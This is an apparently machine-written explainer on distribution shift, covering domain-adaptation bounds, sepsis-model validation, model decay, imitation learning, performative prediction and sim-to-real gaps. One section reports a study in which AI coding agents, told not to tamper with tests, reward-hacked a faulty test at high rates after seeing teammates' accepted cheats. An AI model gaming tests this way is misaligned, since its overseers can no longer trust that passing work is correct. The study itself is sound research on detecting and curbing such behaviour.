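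Models that handle both images and text learn shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples of misleading correlations and tested them on types of correlation they had not been trained on. The more types the training included, the better both models did on the new ones, which means that developers need not list every shortcut in advance. But both models became less accurate on ordinary questions, which suggests that shortcuts had been helping them answer those questions.

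### The Ben-David bound

How bad can the live error be? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper limit. For any rule h in the class of rules that a training procedure can produce,

live error of h ≤ training-domain error of h + d + λ

The training-domain error is what an ordinary held-out test estimates.

The second term, d, measures how much the inputs have changed. Any two rules in the class disagree on some share of the training inputs and some share of the live inputs. The value of d is the largest difference between those two shares across all pairs of rules.

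The third term, λ, is the smallest sum of training-domain error and live error that any single rule in the class can achieve.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong about a live input, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two rules disagree. So the live error of h is at most the live error of h* plus the share of live inputs on which they disagree.
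2. By the definition of d, that share is at most d more than the share of training inputs on which they disagree.
3. They can disagree about a training input only if at least one of them is wrong. So the share of training inputs on which they disagree is at most the sum of their training-domain errors.

Adding these up gives the bound.

In the spam example, suppose that 10% of live messages are links from friends and the rest are like the training data. The "block links" rule has no training error, and d is 10%. The rule's live error is 10% if those links are legitimate and zero if they are spam. The developer can calculate d from unlabelled messages, but it gives only the largest possible increase in error.

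Measuring λ requires correct answers for live inputs. Suppose the images stay the same but every "cat" becomes a "dog". A perfect classifier's training error is zero, and so is d, but any rule that is right in one setting is wrong in the other, so λ is 100%. No number of unlabelled images would reveal this. Before release, the developer usually has no live inputs and has to guess d as well. Large networks are so flexible that, whenever training and live inputs are easy to tell apart, some pair of rules will agree on nearly all the training inputs and disagree on nearly all the live ones. Then d is close to 100% and the bound is useless as a forecast.

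*Lecture 2*, from course notes by Tian (2024), gives a related bound with separate terms for the change in inputs, the change in the correct answers, and the error from learning from a finite sample. More data from the same source shrinks the last term in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the training set, but does not affect the other two.

Adaptation methods try to do better by using unlabelled live data, for instance by giving more weight to training examples that resemble it. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that no such method can be safe without strong assumptions. These methods can fail even when each input keeps the same correct answer and either the live inputs are distributed much like the training inputs or one of the candidate rules works well in both settings. They also construct pairs of tasks that look identical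 in all the developer's data, although reweighting greatly improves the results on one task and badly damages them on the other.

Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, in some settings, unlabelled data reduces the number of labelled examples a learner needs. However, the total amount of data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions.

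### Accuracy on the line

These theorems describe failures that are possible but don't occur in many experiments. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy under shift against its ordinary accuracy. In most of their comparisons the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line".

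The fit was often very tight. R², which is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on newly collected photographs and 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The models lost accuracy under shift, but by a predictable amount, and a model that was more accurate than another before the shift was nearly always more accurate after it.

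Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account. Suppose that the inputs for two classes form two round clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. When each input has many dimensions, a linear classifier's accuracies satisfy

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. With α/γ = 0.7, a model with 95% ordinary accuracy drops to 87.5%, and one with 99% drops to 94.8%. The formula requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifier. It can fail if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the model, or if the shift happens to affect a feature the model relies on.

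It breaks down in some cases, such as Camelyon17 and random noise added to small photographs. For the noisy photographs, R² was only 0.44, though it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. They took networks trained on Camelyon17, retrained the last layer for between one and ten passes through the data, and compared the resulting versions of each network. Higher accuracy on the original hospitals tended to go with lower accuracy at the new one. The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when the team deliberately trained a more varied set of models. They found similar trade-offs to some extent in four of five other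 datasets. Earlier studies could miss this because they compared different networks after a fixed amount of training. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best on held-out data may therefore be discarding the one that would work best after release.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can be more accurate on new data overall, yet less accurate on a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a different hospital system. Across all the X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy at the new site was 0.86. But it was −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, which the team found using an algorithm that searched for the lowest possible correlation.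 Similar subsets made up about half of a collection of online comments and a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs, but only 6% of a set of sketches.

These results need some care because an algorithm that searches for a bad subset will tend to find one. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subsets on models that had not been used in the search, and random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, so pure chance is an unlikely explanation. Whether the subsets correspond to groups a doctor would recognise is less clear. One category of pleural disease was only slightly more common in the selected X-rays (68%) than in the full set (61%). In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. Those percentages refer to subsets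 with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, which can mean that the ranking only loosely tends to reverse.

Researchers also dispute what the straight lines mean. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that they appear because popular benchmarks contain no shifts that would make shortcuts harmful. If so, the lines are good evidence about new photographs of familiar objects but weak evidence about a hospital with different equipment. This warning about benchmarks seems right, but it doesn't make the lines useless, because many real shifts are mild and the shift in the satellite images was a real change between years.

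### Does broad pretraining make new inputs familiar?

Developers pretrain large models on a very broad collection of text or images, then adapt them to particular tasks. Optimists argue that this collection contains something close to almost anything a user will supply. If so, an input may be familiar to the model even when it is out-of-distribution for the task, meaning that its kind is absent or nearly absent from the task's data.

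This has worked better than most of the alternatives. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven image datasets to compare algorithms designed to generalise to new settings, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training was just as good. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes in its review that many earlier gains had come from inconsistent testing. If special algorithms add little, better data is the obvious place to look for improvement.

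Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy both with and without a shift. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained models also followed a different line from models trained from scratch. On satellite images, both groups followed the same line, so a pretrained model lost about as much accuracy under shift as an equally accurate model trained from scratch. One possible reason is that ImageNet shows animals from many viewpoints but provides little training on views from directly overhead. On Camelyon17, pretraining did not make accuracy at the new hospital any easier to predict.

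More recent evidence also suggests that the benefit depends on what the pretraining covered. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) split standard test images by how well the pretrained model already matched them to their labels. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method struggled on the rest. To do well, the model needed both to have similar images in its pretraining data and to have learned them well.

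The argument from pretraining is sound for inputs that resemble public text and images, and most of what people type into a chatbot probably does. It is much weaker for a hospital's own staining process or a company's private database, which a public collection may not contain. Even when an input is familiar, it can be unclear which rule applies, as in Koopman's example of the person with a hand on a stop sign. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment. The evidence supports him that scale doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it doesn't show that scale makes no difference.

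Developers therefore have to measure how much generalisation narrows the gap for each system and each place. A rough measurement may need only a modest number of labelled cases. With 100 independent cases from the new hospital, the standard error of a model's accuracy is at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a Camelyon17 model that scores 95% from one that scores 50%. Measuring accuracy for a particular group of patients takes more cases. If the group makes up 6% of patients, a random sample of 100 will include about six of them, and the hospital would need to label nearly 1,700 cases to reach the same precision for the group.

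## Inputs that change once the system is running

A hospital that labels 100 recent cases learns how well a model works on its patients now, but that result can go out of date. Diseases, staff and clinical routines change whether or not anyone has installed a model. A running system can also change its own inputs through its mistakes and the ways people and other AI agents react to it.

### The Epic sepsis model

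Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US health systems use medical-records software from Epic Systems, which built a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

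In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, covering 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised alerts on 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly.

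Singh attributes the difference between Epic's results and the Michigan team's to how each measured performance, not to drift, even though the training data was at least three years older than the Michigan patients' data. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

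A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital shows how much the model's score depends on when it is measured. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model scored 87% over the whole stay, 62% before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. All three figures come from the same model and hospital, so neither drift nor a change of site can explain the fall. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that a doctor was already worried. Measured over the whole stay, it did at least as well in Michigan as Epic had reported, so drift can explain little of the original gap.

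Differences between sites are large too. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied one definition of sepsis at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A second version, which Epic released in 2022, still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 after each site had adjusted it to local records. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. The team suggests that infections acquired in hospital are harder to predict than those already present on arrival, and that large referral centres treat more complicated cases.

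COVID-19 changed the inputs to a sepsis model used in US hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off after nurses complained. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but the study did not measure accuracy.

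### How fast models decay

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* kept the hospital and the definition of sepsis fixed, which makes the effect of time easier to see. It took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Its performance did decline, but only modestly for such a long gap.

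Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) followed the decline year by year in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*. They replayed the records of 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia in order, as if a model had been running at the time. The model estimated each child's chance of admission, and the sum of these chances was the forecast of beds needed that day. For example, three children with chances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 add up to 1.2 beds.

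A model trained on the first year and never updated fell from an AUROC of 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Its average error in the daily bed forecast grew much more, from 2.73 beds to 10.6, at a hospital that admits about 38 children a day. An equivalent model that the team retrained every week was off by an average of only 1.78 beds in 2024, so admissions had not become harder to predict in general.

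The AUROC held up better because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every child's true chance of admission rises by a quarter, a model that misses the rise still ranks the children correctly but underestimates the number of beds needed. But the overall admission rate rose only from 19.7% to 20.9%, which accounts for about two beds a day, so most of the error must have come from changes in the inputs and in how they related to admission. Williams and colleagues found that this relationship changed most for triage priority, the child's complaint and a few other features. The decline accelerated in early 2022, when COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia.

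A second simulation also found that ranking stayed accurate while forecasts got worse. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model built on data from 2016 and 2017 averaged a slightly higher AUROC over the next six years than on its training data (0.875 against 0.860), while its daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The starting bed error is artificially low because it was measured on the training set. Performance worsened mainly between 2020 and 2022, which the six-year average AUROC does not show.

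The choice of measure can also exaggerate decay. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model whose PR-AUC fell from 0.881 in the first month of testing to 0.777 over the full year. PR-AUC tends to fall when the outcome becomes rarer, and denials had dropped from 44.8% of claims to 33.0%. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common denials are, fell by only 0.035. When the researchers withheld some medical providers from training, the PR-AUC for those providers was 0.677, so moving to an unfamiliar provider lowered the score by about as much as the apparent decline over the year.

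### Why copying errors compound

Drift comes from outside a system, but a system that acts can also lead itself into unfamiliar situations. Engineers often train such systems by imitation. They record an expert and train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. The recordings contain only situations that the expert's decisions led to. If a driving policy steers badly once, it may face a view that appears in none of the recordings, which makes another mistake more likely.

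In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much this can increase a task's total cost. They considered a task with T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a policy that disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε per step in situations the expert reaches.

1. The disagreement rates at the T steps add up to εT, so the chance of at least one disagreement during a run is at most εT.
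2. A run without any disagreement follows the expert's path exactly and costs nothing extra.
3. A run with a disagreement can cost at most T more than the expert's, since no step costs more than 1.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T = εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that limit is 10. If each mistake added only one step's cost and had no effect on later steps, the expected extra cost would be 0.1.

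The cost reaches 10 only if all the risk falls on the first step, so that the policy goes wrong immediately in 10% of runs and stays wrong for all 100 steps. If the risk is the same at every step and the policy never recovers, the cost is about half the bound.

| Steps in the task (ε = 0.001) | Mistakes have no after-effects | Equal risk at each step, no recovery | Upper bound, εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
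| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Held-out testing on the expert's recordings measures ε but does not show which column applies. A policy that is right 99.9% of the time on recorded situations could be excellent or useless on a task of 1,000 steps.

Errors can grow even faster in robotics, where actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, that a policy never matches exactly. A small deviation can widen at every step. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the error can grow as 2ᴴ over H steps in the worst case, or about a millionfold over 20 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this exponential growth.

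Many robot policies therefore predict several actions at once, a technique called action chunking. With chunks of k actions over H steps, the worst-case growth becomes (k + 1)^(H/k), or about 1,300 for k = 5 and H = 20. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* shows that a policy gets the same reduction by choosing each action from an older observation. This gives its latest deviations less chance to directly affect its next action.

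Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that quadratic growth is not inevitable in the simpler setting. Ross and Bagnell's bound takes ε as given, but longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from, which can push ε down. Foster and colleagues train the policy with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to what the expert did. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the policy uses one rule at every step, the policy's shortfall for a given number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to T. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, they found that the shortfall, scaled for task length, did not grow as the task got longer.

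Their result assumes that the expert's own rule is among the policies that training can choose from. This is plausible when the expert is a neural network, as in the walking experiment, but doubtful when the expert is a human driver who sees and knows things the policy doesn't. They show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when experts sometimes vary their actions. They also expect that the instabilities engineers report are real, and say current theory is too coarse to explain them.

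### DAgger

The usual remedy is to collect the expert's advice in the situations the policy actually reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method for doing this.

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy do the task and save every situation it gets into.
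3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The extra cost grows linearly again because ε now measures mistakes in the situations the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. We can turn a run by the expert into a run by the policy by handing over one step at a time, starting with the first. Each handover adds at most u times the chance that the policy and the expert disagree at that step, so after T handovers the extra cost is at most uεT.

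With u = 1, the bound in the earlier example is 0.1 again, and with u = 5 it is 0.5. But if the expert couldn't recover either, u could be as high as 100 and the bound would return to 10. A car trained with DAgger can learn to steer back from the edge of a road, but not to recover after going over a cliff. The new ε may also be higher than the old one, since the policy has to be right in a wider range of situations.

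Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A policy trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and showed no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In a *Super Mario Bros.* simulator, the policy trained only on expert play often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data contained no examples of getting free.

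This method requires a great deal of labelling. Each round of the racing game produced about 1,000 situations for the human to label, or about 15,000 by the fifteenth round. The Mario experiments used 5,000 per round for 20 rounds, but the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so the 100,000 labels needed no human work. In theory, the number of rounds that the guarantee requires grows at least in proportion to T, and a larger T also means longer runs to label in each round. With a real car, someone also has to let a flawed policy drive to find out where it goes wrong.

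### Language models that read their own mistakes

Language-model agents have the same problem, since each action they take becomes part of the text they read next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long sequences of simple steps and reports that they made more errors when the text already contained their earlier errors, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Asking the models to check their own work didn't fully fix this. Showing them only the most recent turns helped considerably, but that works only if the task doesn't depend on earlier ones.

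According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models are no less prone to self-conditioning, but letting a model reason at length before it answers removes the effect. This is good evidence that compounding errors are not a fixed property of language models. It doesn't cover an agent that has deleted the wrong file, because that error has changed the agent's environment as well as the text in its context.

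Researchers have also adapted DAgger to agents that write software. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a student model and a stronger teacher share the turns of a task, and the student then trains on the teacher's answers for the situations they reached. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved consistently on held-out tasks. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a simpler version in which the student starts the task and an expert model takes over at a random turn. When a model provides the labels, labeling takes computing time instead of human hours, but the student can inherit that model's mistakes.

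### Performative prediction

People change their behaviour in response to a system's decisions, and those decisions can change their circumstances. Suppose a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write the live distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the deployed model, and define the model's performative risk as

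PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

Ordinary training assumes that the data distribution stays the same whichever model is deployed. When deployment changes the distribution, a developer can retrain on data collected while the latest model was in use, deploy the result and repeat. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data collected during its own deployment returns the same model.

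Their simplest example uses a biased coin, but it works equally well with borrowers. Suppose two groups of equal size would default at rates of 70% and 30% if the bank's forecasts had no effect. For every 10 points that a forecast lies above or below 50%, the default rate moves 2 points further in the same direction. The bank begins by forecasting 70% for the riskier group, and 74% default. It retrains and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. The forecasts settle at 75%, where they match the outcomes. The table shows the riskier group, and the other group mirrors it.

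| Model | Forecast | Actual defaults | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Model with the lowest performative risk | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The model with the lowest performative risk overstates the difference between the two groups. Its forecasts are wrong, but they push the groups' default rates further apart, and more extreme rates are easier to predict. The bank would lower its prediction error by causing more defaults in the riskier group, so low performative risk may benefit only the forecaster.

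Retraining settled here because the borrowers reacted weakly. Perdomo and colleagues measure the strength of the reaction by a sensitivity s, which limits how far the live distribution can move for a given change in the parameters. The loss function has a minimum curvature γ, and β limits how quickly its slope changes with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most sβ/γ. If s < γ/β, that factor is below 1 and the models converge on a single stable point.

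If people react strongly enough to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. For example, an app might forecast whether a road will be jammed. If it forecasts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If it forecasts a clear road, everyone takes it and it jams. An app retrained on the latest outcome would alternate between the two forecasts forever and always be wrong. Perdomo and colleagues show that no stable model exists in a mathematical version of this case.

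Reaching a stable point doesn't guarantee a good model either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that, when s lies between γ/2β and γ/β, retraining can converge on the model with the highest performative risk. In the borrower example, suppose both groups start with a 50% default rate, and every 10 points a forecast moves from 50% shifts the group's default rate by 6 points in the same direction. If the bank forecasts 100% for one group and 0% for the other, 80% and 20% default, and the squared error is 0.20. Retraining moves the forecasts to 80% and 20%, then to 68% and 32%, and eventually to 50% for everyone, where the error is 0.25. Each round increases the error, but it also makes the bank fairer, since the two groups started out identical.

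These theorems require a loss function with a single well-defined minimum. Most neural networks don't have one, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that researchers have since extended the convergence result to neural networks. The theorems also assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same live distribution, but people may take months to work out how a system treats them. A more basic practical problem is that a developer has no data from D(θ) for the new model before release, and a held-out test uses cases collected under whatever system was running before.

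Hospitals face a version of this problem. In the 2026 study of Epic's second model, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help make itself count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect less likely, but the older model had already been sending alerts at all four sites.

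### People who look for the gaps

Some people deliberately change the inputs a system receives. In strategic classification, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction, each person weighs the benefit of changing their features against the effort it takes. They simulated loan applicants who could adjust some features, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as their age. Each applicant changed the adjustable features in whatever direction lowered their predicted risk, and changed them more when doing so was easier. Their actual chance of default stayed the same, so a given application now indicated a higher risk than before. This is concept shift, and the bank caused it by choosing which features to reward.

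Applicants like these make small adjustments, and retraining can catch up if the adjustments are small enough. Fraudsters are harder to handle because they can switch methods. Suppose a bank keeps lowering the amount at which it blocks suspicious transfers. Thieves send slightly smaller sums until transfers are no longer profitable, then all switch to gift cards. One small change in the threshold has shifted the whole distribution, which violates the assumption behind the convergence theorem. If the bank then retrains only on recent fraud, transfers may become profitable again. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) identifies this smoothness assumption as the main difference between performative prediction and models that start from what people want.

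Adversaries also make estimates of rare events less reliable. The Good–Turing estimate applies when future events come from the same distribution as the log. Suppose a payment filter wrongly approves a kind of transaction that makes up one in a million ordinary payments. In ordinary traffic this flaw hardly matters, and a test on recorded payments would probably miss it. But a thief can try thousands of unusual transactions, find the one that works and repeat it all day. For a system with adversaries, how often a situation appears in past data is therefore a poor guide to how often it will occur after release. A better guide is how hard the situation would be for someone to find and how much they would gain from it.

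### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

A growing share of what an AI agent reads comes from other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether reading such material changes how agents behave. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The 17 preregistered experiments covered 20,111 agents from six commercial models, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

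Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Software flagged likely cheating, and language models that were not told the experimental condition checked the flagged cases.

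Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The file marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

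A follow-up experiment controlled how many accepted cheats appeared in the file.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it was shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The effect therefore depends heavily on the model, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

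The others may have copied partly because the example suggested that cheating was allowed. When the file added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Telling lone agents in a single sentence that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat without seeing an example. The others may also have copied because the example gave them working code for a test that no honest solution could pass. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Both explanations seem right, so rejecting bad work but leaving it visible offers only partial protection.

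Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task as well as on an agent's neighbours. A large team was not enough to start the cheating either, since only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the shared file was empty.

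The effect of a warning depended greatly on its timing. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if the file had already marked it as accepted.

A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have recorded a cheating rate of 7% and missed nearly all of this. Many of the experiments revealed it with a single live agent reading a file that Vaid had prepared, so developers could easily add such files to their ordinary tests. They would still have to guess what the files should contain. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and how often one arises among agents doing real work remains unknown.

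## Where simulators of the physical world depart from it

A robot can fail thousands of times in a simulator without breaking anything, so engineers can safely find a policy's flaws. But the simulator's physics determines what each action does, and the same action may have a different result in the real world. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) lists contact, motor timing, sensor noise and deformable objects among the factors that can strongly affect the sim-to-real gap.

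### Contact, motors and cameras

Physics engines calculate motion in small time steps, and when two solid objects overlap, the engine pushes them apart. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that placed a can in a basket and let go. The can sped up from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within one four-millisecond step and flew out. The benchmark recorded this as a failure by the policy.

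Researchers traced unexplained launches of objects in a simulation to PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine. When calculating distances, the engine treated triangles below a size limit as having no area, including some in a thin basket wall. As a result, it reported that a can was inside the wall, typically by about 21.5 mm, when the two weren't touching. Correcting an overlap of that size in one simulation step means moving the can at about 5.4 m/s. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of the tested policy's 44 failures included an unexplained launch, and the benchmark's scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. After the researchers lowered the limit, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89.

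Friction is hard to simulate partly because it depends on how surfaces deform. In the real-world trials of *PGDG* (2026), a two-armed robot failed mostly because objects slipped unexpectedly. The cardboard object compressed and its edges rounded where the robot pressed on it, but the simulator treated the cardboard as rigid. The researchers think this deformation lowered the real friction and changed the direction of the contact forces. Rope and cloth are even harder to simulate because their shape can change in many more ways.

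Real motors also take time to respond. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, made in a detailed simulator with its own model of the motors. The joints moved about 80 milliseconds, or four control steps, after their commands. A policy trained in a cruder simulator that moved the joints at once could learn to rely on last-moment corrections that would come too late on the real robot. Hardware also varies and wears. Hickok (2026) notes in *SO-101 Bench* that motor offsets differ between copies of the same low-cost arm, and that one group's test objects wore down during its evaluation.

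Rendering matters because most of these policies work from camera images. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies in three existing simulators and on a real robot, then compared the rankings. Their rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. For one simulator, VLA-Arena, the correlation was 1 when the researchers reworded the instructions but 0 when they changed the lighting, blur or contrast. Five policies are too few for a precise estimate, but a simulator that handles language well and images badly would be expected to produce this difference.

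Simulated road users add errors too, such as braking but never swerving. Other errors come from properties that nobody thought to match. Hickok built a simulated copy of a real robot arm's workspace and ran the same five policies in both. One task was to put objects in a plastic bin, and an attempt failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. The real bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily. One policy, GR00T N1.7, put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones.

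### The simulation lemma

A standard result in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) bounds the harm small errors can do. Suppose a policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount γ is below 1. The value of a situation is the expected total of these discounted rewards. It is at most 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

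Suppose the simulator gives the right rewards but slightly wrong probabilities for what happens next. Total variation measures this error as the share of probability that must move to make the simulated and real distributions equal. Let ε be the largest such share across all situations and actions, and let D be the largest difference between the simulated and real values across all situations.

1. Both values include the same immediate reward, so they can differ only in the future rewards, which γ discounts.
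2. The simulated and real values of the next situation may differ by up to D. This contributes at most γD.
3. The simulator may also give the wrong probabilities for the next situation. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so moving a share ε of the probability changes the average by at most ε/(1−γ). This contributes at most γε/(1−γ).

Therefore D ≤ γD + γε/(1−γ), and rearranging gives the simulation lemma:

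D ≤ γε/(1−γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the values can differ by at most 9.9 on a scale of 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this bound counts the same lost probability more than once. Once a simulated run has gone wrong, it can't go wrong again with the same probability. Their corrected bound is

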